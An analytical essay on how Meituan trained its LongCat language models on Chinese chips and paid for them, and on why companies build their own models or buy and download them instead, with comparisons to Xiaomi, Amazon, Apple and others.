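智东西 reports that the chips used for LongCat-2.5 have less than 80 gigabytes of memory each. A 910C has 128, but it consists of two 64-gigabyte halves, which software can treat as separate devices. Meituan may therefore be counting halves, in which case its 50,000 chips would be about 25,000 complete 910Cs.

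According to Huawei's specifications, half a 910C can perform about 376 trillion operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. The required 58 to 78 trillion would be 15 to 21% of that, or 8 to 10% if Meituan counts whole chips rather than halves. No chip reaches its theoretical maximum in training, because it has to wait for data. The Beam developers reached 21% of the maximum on Nvidia's much newer B300, or 18% including time lost to restarts.

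A more direct comparison comes from Huawei. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how the company trained a model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Together they processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 243 per chip. The same rule of thumb turns this into

6 × (39 × 10⁹) × 243 ≈ 57 trillion operations per second

That is almost exactly what LongCat-2.0 would need for a 40-day run. Huawei then improved its software further, and *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a 35% relative gain in chip utilization. The same gain on the larger model would raise the figure to about 77 trillion, which would also be enough for the 30-day run.

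So the claim is plausible. The main doubt is about scale, because 50,000 chips exchange more data and fail more often than 6,000. Huawei is also an interested party, since it sells the chips. But Meituan had a year longer to work on the software, and Tabbit puts the gain from the supernodes at about 30%. Others have also run large models on this hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the post-training of DeepSeek-V4 models on a Huawei superpod.

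Chinese chips still put Meituan at a disadvantage. The Beam developers achieved about 470 trillion operations per second on each B300. At that speed, roughly 6,000 to 8,000 B300s could have replaced Meituan's 50,000 chips.

Meituan may have had earlier practice with such hardware. It says it trained LongCat-Flash on "tens of thousands of accelerators" but does not name their maker, and it mentions Nvidia's H800 only for running the finished model. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with almost the same amount of compute in less than two months, using only 2,048 H800s. If Meituan used 20,000 chips for 30 days, each averaged about 62 trillion operations per second, which is several times less than DeepSeek's chips and close to the estimate for LongCat-2.0. Either these chips were also weaker, and perhaps Chinese, or much of the cluster was doing something else.

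Memory remained a problem for LongCat-2.5, so Meituan divided the model's parameters among the chips instead of keeping full copies. It also arranged the work to keep most of the traffic inside a supernode. According to 秦, this setup raised each chip's output by 86% over a simpler one in one stage of post-training on long texts.

### What Meituan borrowed and what it had to supply

Most of the basic ideas came from published research. The design of LongCat-Flash's experts and the compressed memory in its attention come from DeepSeek. In 2024, other researchers had described the zero-computation experts, the shortcut and the rules for converting settings from small models. For LongCat-2.0, Meituan added DeepSeek's sparse attention and the Muon optimizer. The researcher Keller Jordan had published Muon, and Moonshot had already used it on a trillion-parameter model.

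Meituan apparently borrowed from Xiaomi too. Tabbit mentions "MOPD" in connection with LongCat-2.0, and Xiaomi used that abbreviation for a post-training method it published with MiMo-V2-Flash. In this method, developers first train several specialist models, for instance in mathematics and programming. The general model then generates its own answers, and the specialist models correct it token by token.

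Open software saved Meituan further work. It used a free tool called trafilatura to extract text from web pages. SGLang, a widely used free program for running language models, supported LongCat-Flash from the model's release (LMSYS, *LongCat-Flash*, 2025), so Meituan did not have to persuade developers to install a program of its own.

For LongCat-Flash's mathematics training, Meituan also had "several different LLMs" answer each problem and kept the answer on which they agreed most. This is evidence that the model learned partly from machine-written answers. It does not show that Meituan copied any particular competitor, because Meituan does not name the LLMs and some may have been its own.

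Published methods rarely work unchanged on new hardware. DeepSeek's sparse attention ran badly on Meituan's chips until engineers reorganised how it reads memory. Huawei's first attempt at training Pangu Ultra MoE on its own chips used 18.9% of their theoretical speed, and software changes raised that to 30%. This kind of engineering is probably the largest part of what Meituan had to work out for itself, along with how to pay for the chips.

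Meituan also put a lot of work into its training data. It filtered and deduplicated the text, cut back on advertisements, sports and job listings, and raised the share of science and code to 70% towards the end of general training. It raised that share gradually because a sudden cut in general text had temporarily weakened trial models. To teach the model to act as an agent, Meituan generated 80,000 simulated software tools for 1,600 invented or existing applications, then combined them into tasks of controlled difficulty.

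Meituan's delivery business seems to have contributed little to the model's training. In describing the training data for LongCat-Flash, the company mentions internal reports on business risks, which helped teach the model when to refuse a request, but it doesn't mention customer orders or courier routes. Its services were more useful for testing. Meituan used situations from its own business to build VitaBench, a set of everyday tasks with an average of more than 30 tools for the model to choose from in each.

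## What does it cost, and who pays?

Meituan spends more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) a year on AI, according to Wang Puzhong, who runs its delivery and local services business. 虎嗅's *美团每年砸百亿做AI，王兴不想只做外卖生意* (2026) repeats the figure without giving the year, and adds that chips and other hardware are an important part of it. The results Meituan files with the Hong Kong stock exchange include a larger figure for research and development, which covers more than AI.

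### What Meituan's accounts show

Meituan spent 26.0 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, or 7.1% of its revenue and 23.5% more than in 2024, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. That pays for all of its product development, including the app and the software that assigns orders to couriers. Meituan attributes the 4.9 billion yuan increase to AI and higher staff costs, but does not say how much went to each.

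Wang Puzhong's figure apparently mixes chip purchases with salaries and other running costs, so we can't conclude from it that AI makes up 10 of the 26 billion. Chips are a capital purchase, so Meituan spreads their cost over the years it uses them. If chips cost 10 billion yuan and last five years, they add 2 billion a year to costs.

Meituan's balance sheet provides a rough check on its AI spending. According to its *Announcement of the Results for the Three and Six Months Ended June* (2026), the value of its property and equipment rose from 38.7 to 43.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, even after 5.7 billion of depreciation. Meituan must therefore have added about 10.3 billion yuan of these assets in six months. They include warehouses, shops and shared bicycles as well as chips, so AI spending of somewhat over 10 billion yuan a year is believable, but a figure several times as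 large would be hard to reconcile with the accounts.

A model's final training run is probably a small part of that total. If LongCat-2.0 took two million chip-days to train, the run would cost 480 million yuan at an assumed price of 10 yuan per chip-hour, or about 5% of a year's AI spending. The rest goes to failed experiments, smaller models, salaries, chips for later use and running the models.

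Running the models can be expensive. In February and March 2026, Meituan encouraged all its employees to use AI agents, and the bill reached more than 10 million yuan a day, according to a speech by Wang Puzhong reported in *曾经日耗千万“养虾”，王莆中聊美团AI应用四阶段* (陆, 2026). At that rate, Meituan would have spent the assumed cost of training LongCat-2.0 in under seven weeks. Wang also said that the agents' errors had disrupted real work.

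### Spending during the price war

Meituan released its first large model during the most expensive price war in its history. In 2025, Alibaba and JD.com offered heavy discounts to win food delivery customers, and Meituan matched them. The three companies spent more than 100 billion yuan on subsidies and related selling costs in two quarters, according to TechNode's *China's food delivery price war sees Meituan, Alibaba, JD.com incur $14B* (2025).

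The table shows Meituan's results in billions of yuan. The core business is food delivery, other fast deliveries, and bookings for restaurants, hotels and other local services.

| Quarter | Research and development | Change from a year earlier | Operating result of the core business | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 6.9 | +31% | −14.1 | −18.6 |
| Q4 2025 | 7.0 | +30% | −10.0 | −15.1 |
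| Q1 2026 | 7.0 | +22% | −2.0 | −6.8 |
| Q2 2026 | 7.7 | +23% | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Q3 2026 | 7.7 | +11% | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Meituan lost 40.6 billion yuan over three quarters without cutting research and development (R&D). In the third quarter of 2025, when the loss was largest, it spent 31% more on R&D than a year earlier, mainly because of AI, according to Yicai Global's *Meituan Posts Third-Quarter Loss Amid China Consumer Subsidy Battle*. A year later it returned to profit, earning 2.07 billion yuan, and again named AI as the main reason for higher R&D spending, according to 金融界's *美团三季度扭亏为盈，研发开支同比增11.3%主要因AI投入增加* (2026).

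Meituan did not give up AI when money was short, but cutting it would not have saved much. Meituan's *Announcement of the Results for the Three Months Ended September 30, 2025* (2025) shows that selling and marketing costs rose by 16.3 billion yuan from a year earlier, ten times the increase in research and development spending. Cancelling its LongCat AI models altogether would still have left Meituan with a large loss.

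The company covered its loss with savings and by borrowing and issuing notes. Few AI labs could keep training models after a loss of this size. The company's operations used 13.8 billion yuan of cash in 2025, after generating 57.1 billion in 2024, but it still had about 167 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025.

### Xiaomi and the companies with cloud businesses

Xiaomi has been more open about its AI budget. In March 2026 its chief executive, Lei Jun, promised to invest at least 60 billion yuan in AI over three years, an average of 20 billion a year. Lei also said the 2026 budget for AI research had passed an earlier figure of 16 billion, as Park and Baptista reported for Reuters. These figures cover only AI, but they may include more than MiMo, since Xiaomi also develops AI for its cars and home devices. Xiaomi could still spend less than the 60 billion it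 promised.

Xiaomi expected to spend a total of 32 to 33 billion yuan on research and development in 2025 and about 40 billion in 2026, according to TechNode (2025). AI would then make up at least 40% of the 2026 total.

Wang Xing has said that Meituan has probably been the largest investor in AI in China since early 2023, apart from companies with cloud businesses. Xiaomi's 2026 budget makes that doubtful for the current year, but Meituan may still be ahead over the whole period.

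Companies with cloud businesses spend far more, but their published figures cover different things:

| Company | Amount | What it covers | AI alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | Over 10 billion yuan a year | AI, including hardware | Yes |
| Meituan | 22.4 billion yuan, January to September 2026 | All research and development | No |
| Xiaomi | Over 16 billion yuan in 2026 | AI research budget | Yes |
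| Alibaba | Over 200 billion yuan, January to September 2026 | Capital spending plus research and development | No |
| Tencent | Over 200 billion yuan, January to September 2026 | Capital spending plus research and development | No |
| ByteDance | 200 billion yuan in 2026 | AI infrastructure budget | Yes |
| Amazon | About $200 billion planned for 2026 | All capital spending | No |

The figures for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance come from 虎嗅, which also reports that ByteDance raised its budget from 160 billion yuan in May. Amazon announced its plan in February 2026. If Meituan kept adding property and equipment at its first-half pace, its figure on the same basis as Alibaba's would be just under 40 billion yuan, less than a fifth as much.

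That comparison exaggerates how much more the cloud companies spend on their own models. Alibaba and Amazon buy many of their chips to rent out, and Amazon's capital spending also includes warehouses. Some of the machines in its data centres train and run Anthropic's models. None of these totals shows what Qwen4-Max or Ergo cost.

### An AI lab has to find the money elsewhere

The Chinese AI lab Z.ai had revenue of about 312 million yuan in 2024. It spent about 2.2 billion on research and development, or seven yuan for every yuan of revenue, and lost nearly 3 billion. It depended on investors to cover the shortfall, and in January 2026 it listed its shares in Hong Kong. Meituan spent 0.07 yuan on research for every yuan of revenue in 2025.

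A lab that depends on investors has to persuade them again before its money runs out, usually by showing better models or faster growth. Meituan's managers can continue with LongCat as long as the rest of the company can cover the cost. Wang Xing has unusual freedom to do so because special shares gave him about 45% of the votes on most matters in March 2026.

Meituan held a 3.86% stake in Z.ai in June 2026. In the second quarter, a group of investments that includes this stake gained 22.2 billion yuan in value, more than twice Wang Puzhong's yearly figure for AI. The gain does not count towards Meituan's profit, and a lock-up period prevented Meituan from selling its Z.ai shares straight away. Meituan also holds a stake in Moonshot, according to 虎嗅, so some profit from its older business has gone to AI labs that compete with LongCat.

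### How deliveries and phones pay for the models

In a cross-subsidy, a profitable business covers the costs of an unprofitable one. At Meituan, the money comes largely from restaurants, shops and hotels. In the second quarter of 2026, they paid most of the 39.6 billion yuan that the core business earned from merchant services, mainly commissions and advertising. Customers also pay large sums in delivery fees, but much of that money goes to couriers. At Xiaomi, the money comes from buyers of phones, cars and household devices.

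In that quarter, Meituan's core business made an operating profit of 5.7 billion yuan. Newer businesses, such as grocery shops and delivery abroad, lost 1.7 billion. Costs that Meituan does not assign to either group, including company-wide AI investment, came to another 1.2 billion after investment gains offset part of them. The company as a whole made an operating profit of 2.7 billion.

Wang Puzhong's figure of 10 billion yuan a year comes to 2.5 billion every three months, or 44% of the core business's operating profit in that quarter. In 2024, before the price war, 10 billion would have been only 19% of the core business's 52.4 billion yuan profit. These percentages show how large the spending is relative to profit, but not its exact effect on profit, because the company spreads the cost of chips over several years.

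Food delivery is an unreliable source of money for such a project. It often earns a profit of only a few tenths of a yuan or less per order, according to 每经网's *补贴泡沫出清后增长超预期 美团三季报验证高质量修复成色* (2026). At half a yuan per order, Meituan would need 20 billion orders to earn 10 billion yuan. If another price war eliminates that profit, Meituan will have to draw on income from hotel and restaurant bookings, on advertising income or on its savings.

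Chips are harder to pay for without a cloud business. They lose value whether or not anyone uses them, and training needs a large cluster for weeks or months, then much less until the next run. If chips sit idle half the time, each hour of useful work costs twice as much as it would with full use. Alibaba can rent its spare chips to cloud customers, who pay even if Qwen turns out badly. Meituan has to use them for its own work, such as experiments, answering users' requests and running tools for merchants, or leave them idle.

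Meituan has some outside income from AI, including API sales. It also charges 9.9 yuan a week for the professional version of its Tabbit browser, according to 王 in *美团王兴再谈AI投资 称不超财务能力盲目投入*. At that price, Tabbit would need about 19 million year-round subscribers to bring in 10 billion yuan a year, before subtracting the cost of serving them.

The main return would have to come from savings inside the company. On an earnings call on 27 November 2026, Wang Xing said that AI was improving efficiency in software development, customer service and operations, and that the savings should gradually cover the added spending over the medium to long term. The older delivery business is subsidising LongCat until that happens, but if it does, LongCat will be an ordinary investment in that business.

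### Why will Meituan's AI spending fall in 2027?

On the same call, Wang Xing said Meituan expected lower AI capital spending in 2027 than in 2026 because its 2026 orders had already secured some computing power for future use, according to 钛媒体's *美团王兴：预计明年AI相关的资本支出将低于今年*. The forecast covers purchases such as chips, not the salaries of the LongCat team or the cost of electricity.

The simplest interpretation is that Meituan bought chips early and now needs fewer. Chips ordered in 2026 can train models in 2027 or later, so a fall in purchases doesn't mean a fall in computing. Meituan already had enough chips to train LongCat-2.0, and LongCat-2.5 probably needed only about a tenth as much new computing. Weak profits are a less likely explanation, because they would probably have forced Meituan to cut AI spending in 2025, when it lost 18.6 billion yuan in a quarter, rather than after it became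 profitable again.

Meituan's AI spending may have reached the most that its core business can fund. The core business made an operating profit of 5.7 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 14.6 billion two years earlier. The whole company kept less than 2% of its revenue as profit. In the first half of the year, operations brought in 2.7 billion yuan in cash, while Meituan added roughly 10 billion in property and equipment. The newer businesses also need money, although 东方财富网's *美团三季度实现盈利 王兴：明年AI资本支出将下降* (2026) reports that their loss narrowed to 1.3 billion yuan in the third quarter.

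At the 2026 shareholder meeting, Wang Xing said Meituan would consider its cash flow and not spend on AI beyond its financial capacity, according to 王. In November, he added that the pace of AI investment would follow the company's overall financial plan and expected returns, as 赵 (2026) reports in *美团王兴：与微信小微合作按计划推进，美团明年AI资本开支将低于今年*. By then, growth in research and development spending had slowed to 11%, about half the rate of the two previous quarters, and spending was almost unchanged from the second quarter.

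Early buying is the better explanation for a fall in 2027 alone. Meituan could afford more chips, since it had about 168 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, against about 89 billion in borrowings and notes. But the core business probably limits how much Meituan considers sensible to spend over several years, and that limit is far below what Alibaba or ByteDance can spend. The accounts for 2027 and 2028 should help show which explanation is right. If Meituan only bought early, research and development spending should hold up in 2027, and chip orders should recover once it is fully using the chips it has. If both keep falling, the core business has probably become the constraint.

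### Public money in China and South Korea

Chinese local governments subsidise computing. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had complained that these chips used more power than Nvidia's. In July 2025, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers that help companies pay for rented computing.

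None of this shows that public money paid for LongCat. Meituan's results for the first half of 2026 have no separate line for government grants. Any grants recorded as other gains would fall under "others", which came to 856 million yuan net of any losses in that category. Meituan spent 14.7 billion yuan on research and development over the same period. Cheaper electricity would not appear as income, because it lowers a cost.

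Even a large discount on electricity would cover little of Meituan's AI spending. If its 50,000 chips each draw one kilowatt, including cooling, and electricity costs 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, powering them constantly for a year would cost about 175 million yuan. Halving that bill would save less than 1% of the 10 billion yuan Meituan spends on AI. State support for Chinese chipmakers could matter more if it lowers chip prices, but Meituan's accounts cannot show by how much.

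South Korea supports its model builders directly. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams to develop "sovereign" models, which the country can build and control without relying on foreign developers. The teams came from SK Telecom, LG, Naver, the game company NCSoft and the AI start-up Upstage. Another game company, Krafton, joined SK Telecom's team.

The government planned to spend about 530 billion won ($390 million), mostly on access to chips, data and help hiring researchers. It made the teams compete for this support by testing their models and dropping the weaker entries. SK Telecom's A.X K1 and LG's K-EXAONE passed the first round in January 2026, while Naver and NC AI, a subsidiary of NCSoft, were eliminated. Naver had used part of Alibaba's Qwen in its model, which conflicted with the aim of building one independently.

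At the exchange rate of March 2026, the programme is worth about 2.7 billion yuan, roughly a quarter of what Meituan spends on AI in a year. Several teams share the money, so it cannot pay for models of LongCat's size every year. But it lowers the cost of a first attempt and gives a telephone or game company a reason to train its own model even if its customers have not asked for one.

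## Why build a model when one can be bought or downloaded?

Instead of training a model, Meituan could buy access to a good one through an API, which requires no research team or special chips. But the supplier would set the price, decide when to retire old versions and receive the text of every request.

Meituan could also download an open-weight model from Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai, train it further on its own data and run it on its own chips. It would then not have to pay for the pre-training. Under a permissive licence such as MIT, the developer cannot take back a version that Meituan has already downloaded.

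Training a model from scratch is the most expensive choice, and the result may be worse than a free model. Companies and observers give six main reasons for doing it anyway: control of a central technology, security of supply, lower cost at scale, fit with the company's own data and tasks, the skill needed to use AI well, and reputation among investors and recruits. Several of these are better reasons to use AI, or to run a model in-house, than to train one.

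### The economics of making or buying

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies do some work themselves because buying it from others has its own costs, such as finding suppliers and negotiating contracts. Oliver Williamson later developed this into a theory of what companies should make themselves. Much of it concerns the "hold-up" problem, in which a supplier exploits a customer who can't easily leave. If switching suppliers would cost a customer 100 million yuan, the current supplier can raise its prices by almost that much without losing the customer. A company that expects this may prefer to make the product itself, even if that costs more.

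Switching between language models is fairly easy. Many suppliers accept requests in the same format, so a developer can often change models by editing a few lines of code. Instructions and agents that developers have tuned to one model may need more work. A company in China can also choose among several good domestic suppliers, which makes it hard for any one of them to raise prices sharply. A more serious danger is that every supplier of the best models might refuse to sell, in which case switching wouldn't help.

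### What the companies say

In May 2026, Nathan Lambert published *Notes from inside China's AI labs* in Interconnects after visiting Meituan, Xiaomi, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers. He describes a "technology ownership mentality". Meituan and Ant Group expect language models to be central to future products, so they want a strong model of their own that they can privately adapt for each product. Lambert writes that similar American companies "would just buy services". DoorDash, Meituan's American counterpart, bought access to Anthropic's Claude through AWS and used it to build an automated phone line for its couriers.

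Lambert found the same preference for in-house work in training data. Researchers said that Chinese data suppliers were often of poor quality, so they spent much of their time building the models' practice tasks themselves. Poor suppliers are an ordinary reason to make something rather than buy it, but that reason doesn't apply to the models, because Chinese labs publish some of the best open models in the world.

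Researchers often told Lambert that the business side was not their problem, so Lambert's account is better evidence of how they think than of why their employers pay for the work.

In a 2025 interview with Interconnects, Richard Bian, who leads product and growth for Ant Group's Ling models, said DeepSeek had inspired the project by showing that building such models was not only for the richest companies. He said Ant needed to master the fundamentals of AI to support its payment, insurance and technology businesses over the next five to ten years, and could not "give up on that initiative."

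DeepSeek had just published a strong model that Ant could have downloaded. Ant took the model as evidence that it could train one too, so it apparently wanted more than a good model to use. Bian was less certain about the returns and said it was hard to conclude that current AI products gave users enough value. Bian also said the decision to start the project came from higher up in the company.

Bian compared a language model to the kernel of an operating system, the core program that the others rely on, and noted that few people can write one. But most internet companies run their servers on Linux, a kernel that others wrote and published, so the comparison does not show that Ant needed its own model. One difference is that anyone can read and repair Linux's source code, whereas people can learn little from a model's weights about how to make the next version.

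Wang Xing made his "token factory" remark in August 2026, when Ronald Keung of Goldman Sachs asked whether Meituan could make money from LongCat beyond using it internally. Meituan's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives the remark in English as "we are not going to compete to be a token factory", while Zhitongcaijing's *Meituan (03690) Wang Xing* (2026) has "We will not be a token factory". Meituan's wording is slightly more consistent with selling tokens on the side, which the company does.

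Wang also told Keung that, for Meituan, AI was "less about competing on the models" and more about changing its organisation, products and ways of working. That explains why Meituan uses AI, but a downloaded model could serve that purpose too. Wang's one argument for Meituan's own system was that training and running models on Chinese hardware gives Meituan an advantage in long-term cost and control. But other developers' models can also run on Chinese hardware.

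### Could suppliers cut them off?

American AI labs already refuse to sell to Chinese companies. Anthropic's terms had long excluded customers in China, but some Chinese companies bought access through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in an excluded region. Anthropic gave national security as its main reason, and added that such customers might use Claude to improve competing models. OpenAI does not offer its products in China either, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

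Individual programmers still get around the ban. Every Chinese developer who discussed tools with Lambert mentioned building software with Claude. But Meituan could hardly run a service for millions of customers on access that the supplier forbids and could cut off at any time.

The ban prevents Meituan from buying the best American models, but the company can still buy or download Chinese ones. The ban also came too late to explain Meituan's original decision to build, since Meituan had agreed 27 months earlier to buy the start-up Light Year. However, Meituan might already have expected American labs to keep China out.

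A stronger reason to be able to train a model is that developers may stop releasing open ones. A company that downloads Qwen today has no right to the next version, and Alibaba did withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max. Moonshot and DeepSeek could do the same if selling access became more profitable. The company would still have the old model, but it would fall further behind every month. The company could buy access to a domestic closed model instead, but the seller might be a competitor, as Alibaba is to Meituan in food delivery.

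Meituan could get this insurance for less by keeping a smaller team that could scale up when needed. Keeping up with the best open models every year makes sense only if the company expects such a change soon, or if its team would lose the skill without practice.

### Do chip controls favour building?

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but in January 2026 it began to consider individual applications for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from an older generation. By 11 May it had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and notes that approved chips have not necessarily been sold.

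China's government then held back most of the imports to reduce dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That month Nvidia stopped the shipments, and the US blocked Chinese companies from remotely using the latest chips in other countries.

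Two governments can interrupt the supply, which gives Meituan a good reason to use Chinese chips but is not in itself a reason to train its own model. Training requires many chips beyond those that run the finished model, so a company short of chips could save many by leaving pre-training to Moonshot.

One reason to build a model is that a company can design it for the chips it can get. But the company could also adapt a downloaded model to those chips, much as Ant Group redesigned its older Ling model without starting from scratch.

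### When does building cost less than buying?

Training has a high fixed cost, while a customer who buys access pays for each token. Building can therefore become cheaper once a company uses enough tokens. Meituan's AI spending of 10 billion yuan a year is about $1.5 billion at the exchange rate that Faisal (2026) uses in *Meituan Swings Back to Profit in Q3*. If Meituan spent all of it on tokens at a price of p dollars per million, it could buy

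tokens per day = (1.5 × 10⁹ / 365) × (10⁶ / p)

Buying would cost less than Meituan's whole AI budget unless the company used more than about 4.1 trillion tokens a day at $1 per million tokens, or about 0.41 trillion a day at $10. The lower price is above what Xiaomi charges for its best model, and the higher one is closer to what the leading American labs charge.

Meituan's spending on employees' AI agents peaked at more than 10 million yuan a day in early 2026, which is the best indication of the company's own use. That would buy 1.5 trillion tokens a day at $1 per million, or 0.15 trillion at $10. At either price, this is a little over a third of the break-even volume.

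Customers could use far more tokens. Meituan handled about 150 million deliveries on its busiest day in July 2025. If an assistant used 10,000 tokens for each of 100 million orders a day, it would use 1 trillion tokens daily. At $1 per million tokens, each order would cost about 0.07 yuan, which Meituan could probably afford. At $10, each would cost about 0.66 yuan, more than Meituan often earns from a delivery. A food delivery company therefore needs a cheap model for such a service, whether or not it trains the model itself.

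Some companies operate far above the break-even volume. ByteDance, which runs the popular assistant Doubao and also sells access to its models, reported more than 50 trillion tokens a day in December 2025. Meituan might reach 4.1 trillion a day if most of its orders involved an assistant and each used several tens of thousands of tokens, but its known use is far lower.

This comparison somewhat overstates the cost of building a model, because the 10 billion yuan also pays for running models and for products such as the Tabbit browser, which Meituan might develop anyway. If only half the money goes into developing models, the break-even volume falls by half, to about 2.1 trillion tokens a day at $1 per million. But Meituan would still have to pay to run its own model, which raises the break-even volume.

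Downloading sets a harder test for the cost argument. A downloaded model has no training cost, and Meituan could run it on the same chips as LongCat. Its own model would save money only if it were cheaper to run:

break-even volume = yearly development cost / saving per token

If development costs 5 billion yuan a year, half of the AI budget, and LongCat costs 10 cents less per million tokens to run than the best free alternative, Meituan would need to process about 21 trillion tokens a day to recover the cost. The 10-cent saving is a generous assumption, since Xiaomi charges only 43.5 cents per million input tokens. Even if the final training run were the only expense, at the earlier estimate of 480 million yuan, Meituan would need to process about 2 trillion tokens a day for a year.

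Cost can therefore explain why a company with many users would run a model on its own chips instead of paying high API prices, but not why Meituan trained one, unless Meituan expects AI use to grow many times over or free models to disappear. By November 2026, Wang Xing was promising to weigh business gains against the cost of running models, as 赵 (2026) reports in *美团回应与微信合作进展，CEO王兴最新发声*.

### Does a company's own model fit its work better?

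Wang Xing also said in November that LongCat research would focus on the abilities local services need, according to 东方财富网. The training data Meituan has described shows little sign of this so far, and apart from VitaBench, many of the company's published tests cover programming, web research or office work.

Much of Meituan's information would be of little use inside a model's parameters because menus, prices and delivery times change too often. An agent can look them up when a customer asks, using any model that handles software tools well. Meituan's merchant tool, Miaoshou, has served more than 2 million businesses, and the sales records it works with are valuable whichever model is used. According to 赵, Wang similarly said that Meituan's advantage was its combination of data on local demand with payment, delivery and after-sales service.

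Further training can teach a downloaded model a company's tasks and style, but it can't easily change the model's size, which affects how fast it answers and how much memory it needs. Getting a model of the right size is therefore a better reason for Xiaomi to train small models for its phones and cars than for Meituan to train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

### Does a company have to build models to use them well?

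In 1990, the management researchers Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a company's own research helps it recognise and use other people's discoveries, an ability they called "absorptive capacity". This ability matters in AI because the best methods change every few months. A team that has trained a large model can judge which new method is worth copying, find out why a model fails and negotiate better with suppliers.

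Meituan found out why DeepSeek's attention method was slow on its chips and fixed the problem. A company that had only ever bought API access would have struggled to do this.

But a company can learn much of this more cheaply. It can train small models, as Xiaomi did with MiMo-7B, or continue training a large one it has downloaded. Building a model also doesn't guarantee that the company will use it well. Meituan had been working on LongCat for about three years when its employees' agents made errors that disrupted real work. 虎嗅 reports that one team builds LongCat while another, GN06, develops Tabbit and other AI products, so what the first team learns does not automatically reach the second.

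Gaining in-house skill is still one of the more convincing reasons to build a model, because a company cannot download it. This justifies keeping a capable research team, but perhaps not paying for a new flagship model every few months.

### Investors and recruits

A strong model can make a delivery company look like a technology company, which investors often value more highly. Meituan's managers are unlikely to give this as a reason, so the evidence is indirect. Analysts' questions about LongCat on earnings calls are mostly about costs and returns, and Wang has responded by promising discipline and lower spending on AI equipment in 2027. Meituan would have little reason to advertise spending cuts if it were building the model mainly to impress investors.

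The argument that building a model helps a company recruit researchers is stronger. Lambert heard that researchers in China change employers often and tend to go wherever the mood seems best. Many of them want to work on large models, so a company that only adapts other companies' models would probably find it harder to hire them. Xiaomi's recruitment of Luo Fuli from DeepSeek shows that an ambitious project can attract a well-known researcher. But hiring people to build a model is only worthwhile if the company needs the model or gives them other useful work.

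### Why does Amazon build models when it owns part of Anthropic?

Amazon can buy the best American models, and it owns shares in two of the labs that make them. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. In April 2026, it promised up to $25 billion more, while Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026, Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which expanded its contract to rent computing from AWS.

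These sums are far larger than anything Amazon is known to have spent on Nova or Ergo. Amazon also uses Claude for its own demanding work. Its programming tool, Kiro, relied on Claude at its launch in July 2025, and the new version of the Alexa voice assistant combines Claude with Nova. Ergo's low score on Amazon's internal set of very long tasks suggests that Amazon still needs an outside supplier for the hardest jobs.

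Economists call it tapered integration when a company makes some of what it needs and buys the rest. By making some itself, the company learns what the product costs to make and has an alternative when it negotiates with suppliers. Amazon has good reason to want an alternative to Claude, because Anthropic also sells Claude through Google's and Microsoft's clouds and AWS cannot count on having it exclusively. Amazon also doesn't have to share the revenue with Anthropic when an AWS customer chooses Amazon's Nova models instead of Claude.

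Price is another likely motive. When Amazon introduced Nova in December 2024, it said the models cost at least 75% less than the best ones of similar ability on AWS. A retailer that processes huge numbers of product descriptions and customer questions may get more value from a cheap model that is good enough than from the best one.

The shares also protect Amazon against hold-up. If Anthropic raises its prices, Amazon pays more as a customer but gains as a shareholder. Meituan has similar protection on a smaller scale through its stakes in Moonshot and Z.ai and, according to 虎嗅, in the Chinese chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX. These small stakes don't give Meituan control of the companies, but they let it share in the profits if one becomes a powerful supplier.

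Meituan also uses outside models. Its Tabbit product offers users models from rival developers as well as LongCat, so Meituan apparently doesn't consider it essential to run every AI product on its own model.

### Companies that bought, adapted or stopped

Apple has far more money than Meituan and has trained its own models for years, yet it chose to buy. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models, including those behind the voice assistant Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had reported a price of about $1 billion a year, two-thirds of what Meituan spends on all its AI work. Apple said its AI features would continue to run on its devices and private cloud, so it could keep control of customers' data without training the underlying model.

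Apple turned to Alibaba for AI on iPhones sold in China, where Google does not offer Gemini. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed the arrangement in February 2025.

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a program for writing software, released Composer 2, a model it built by further training the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed the model's origin only after a developer found the name of the base model. According to the company, about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into that base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor got a model suited to its product without paying for pre-training. It could have relied on Claude, which it also offered to customers, but Claude's developer, Anthropic, sells a competing programming tool.

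Databricks and Snowflake, two American companies that store and analyse other companies' data, built their own AI models and then stopped. In March 2024, Databricks published DBRX, which had 132 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active, and cost about $10 million to train. Training it on 12 trillion tokens took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter as much as LongCat-2.0 took. Snowflake followed a month later with Arctic, which had 480 billion parameters.

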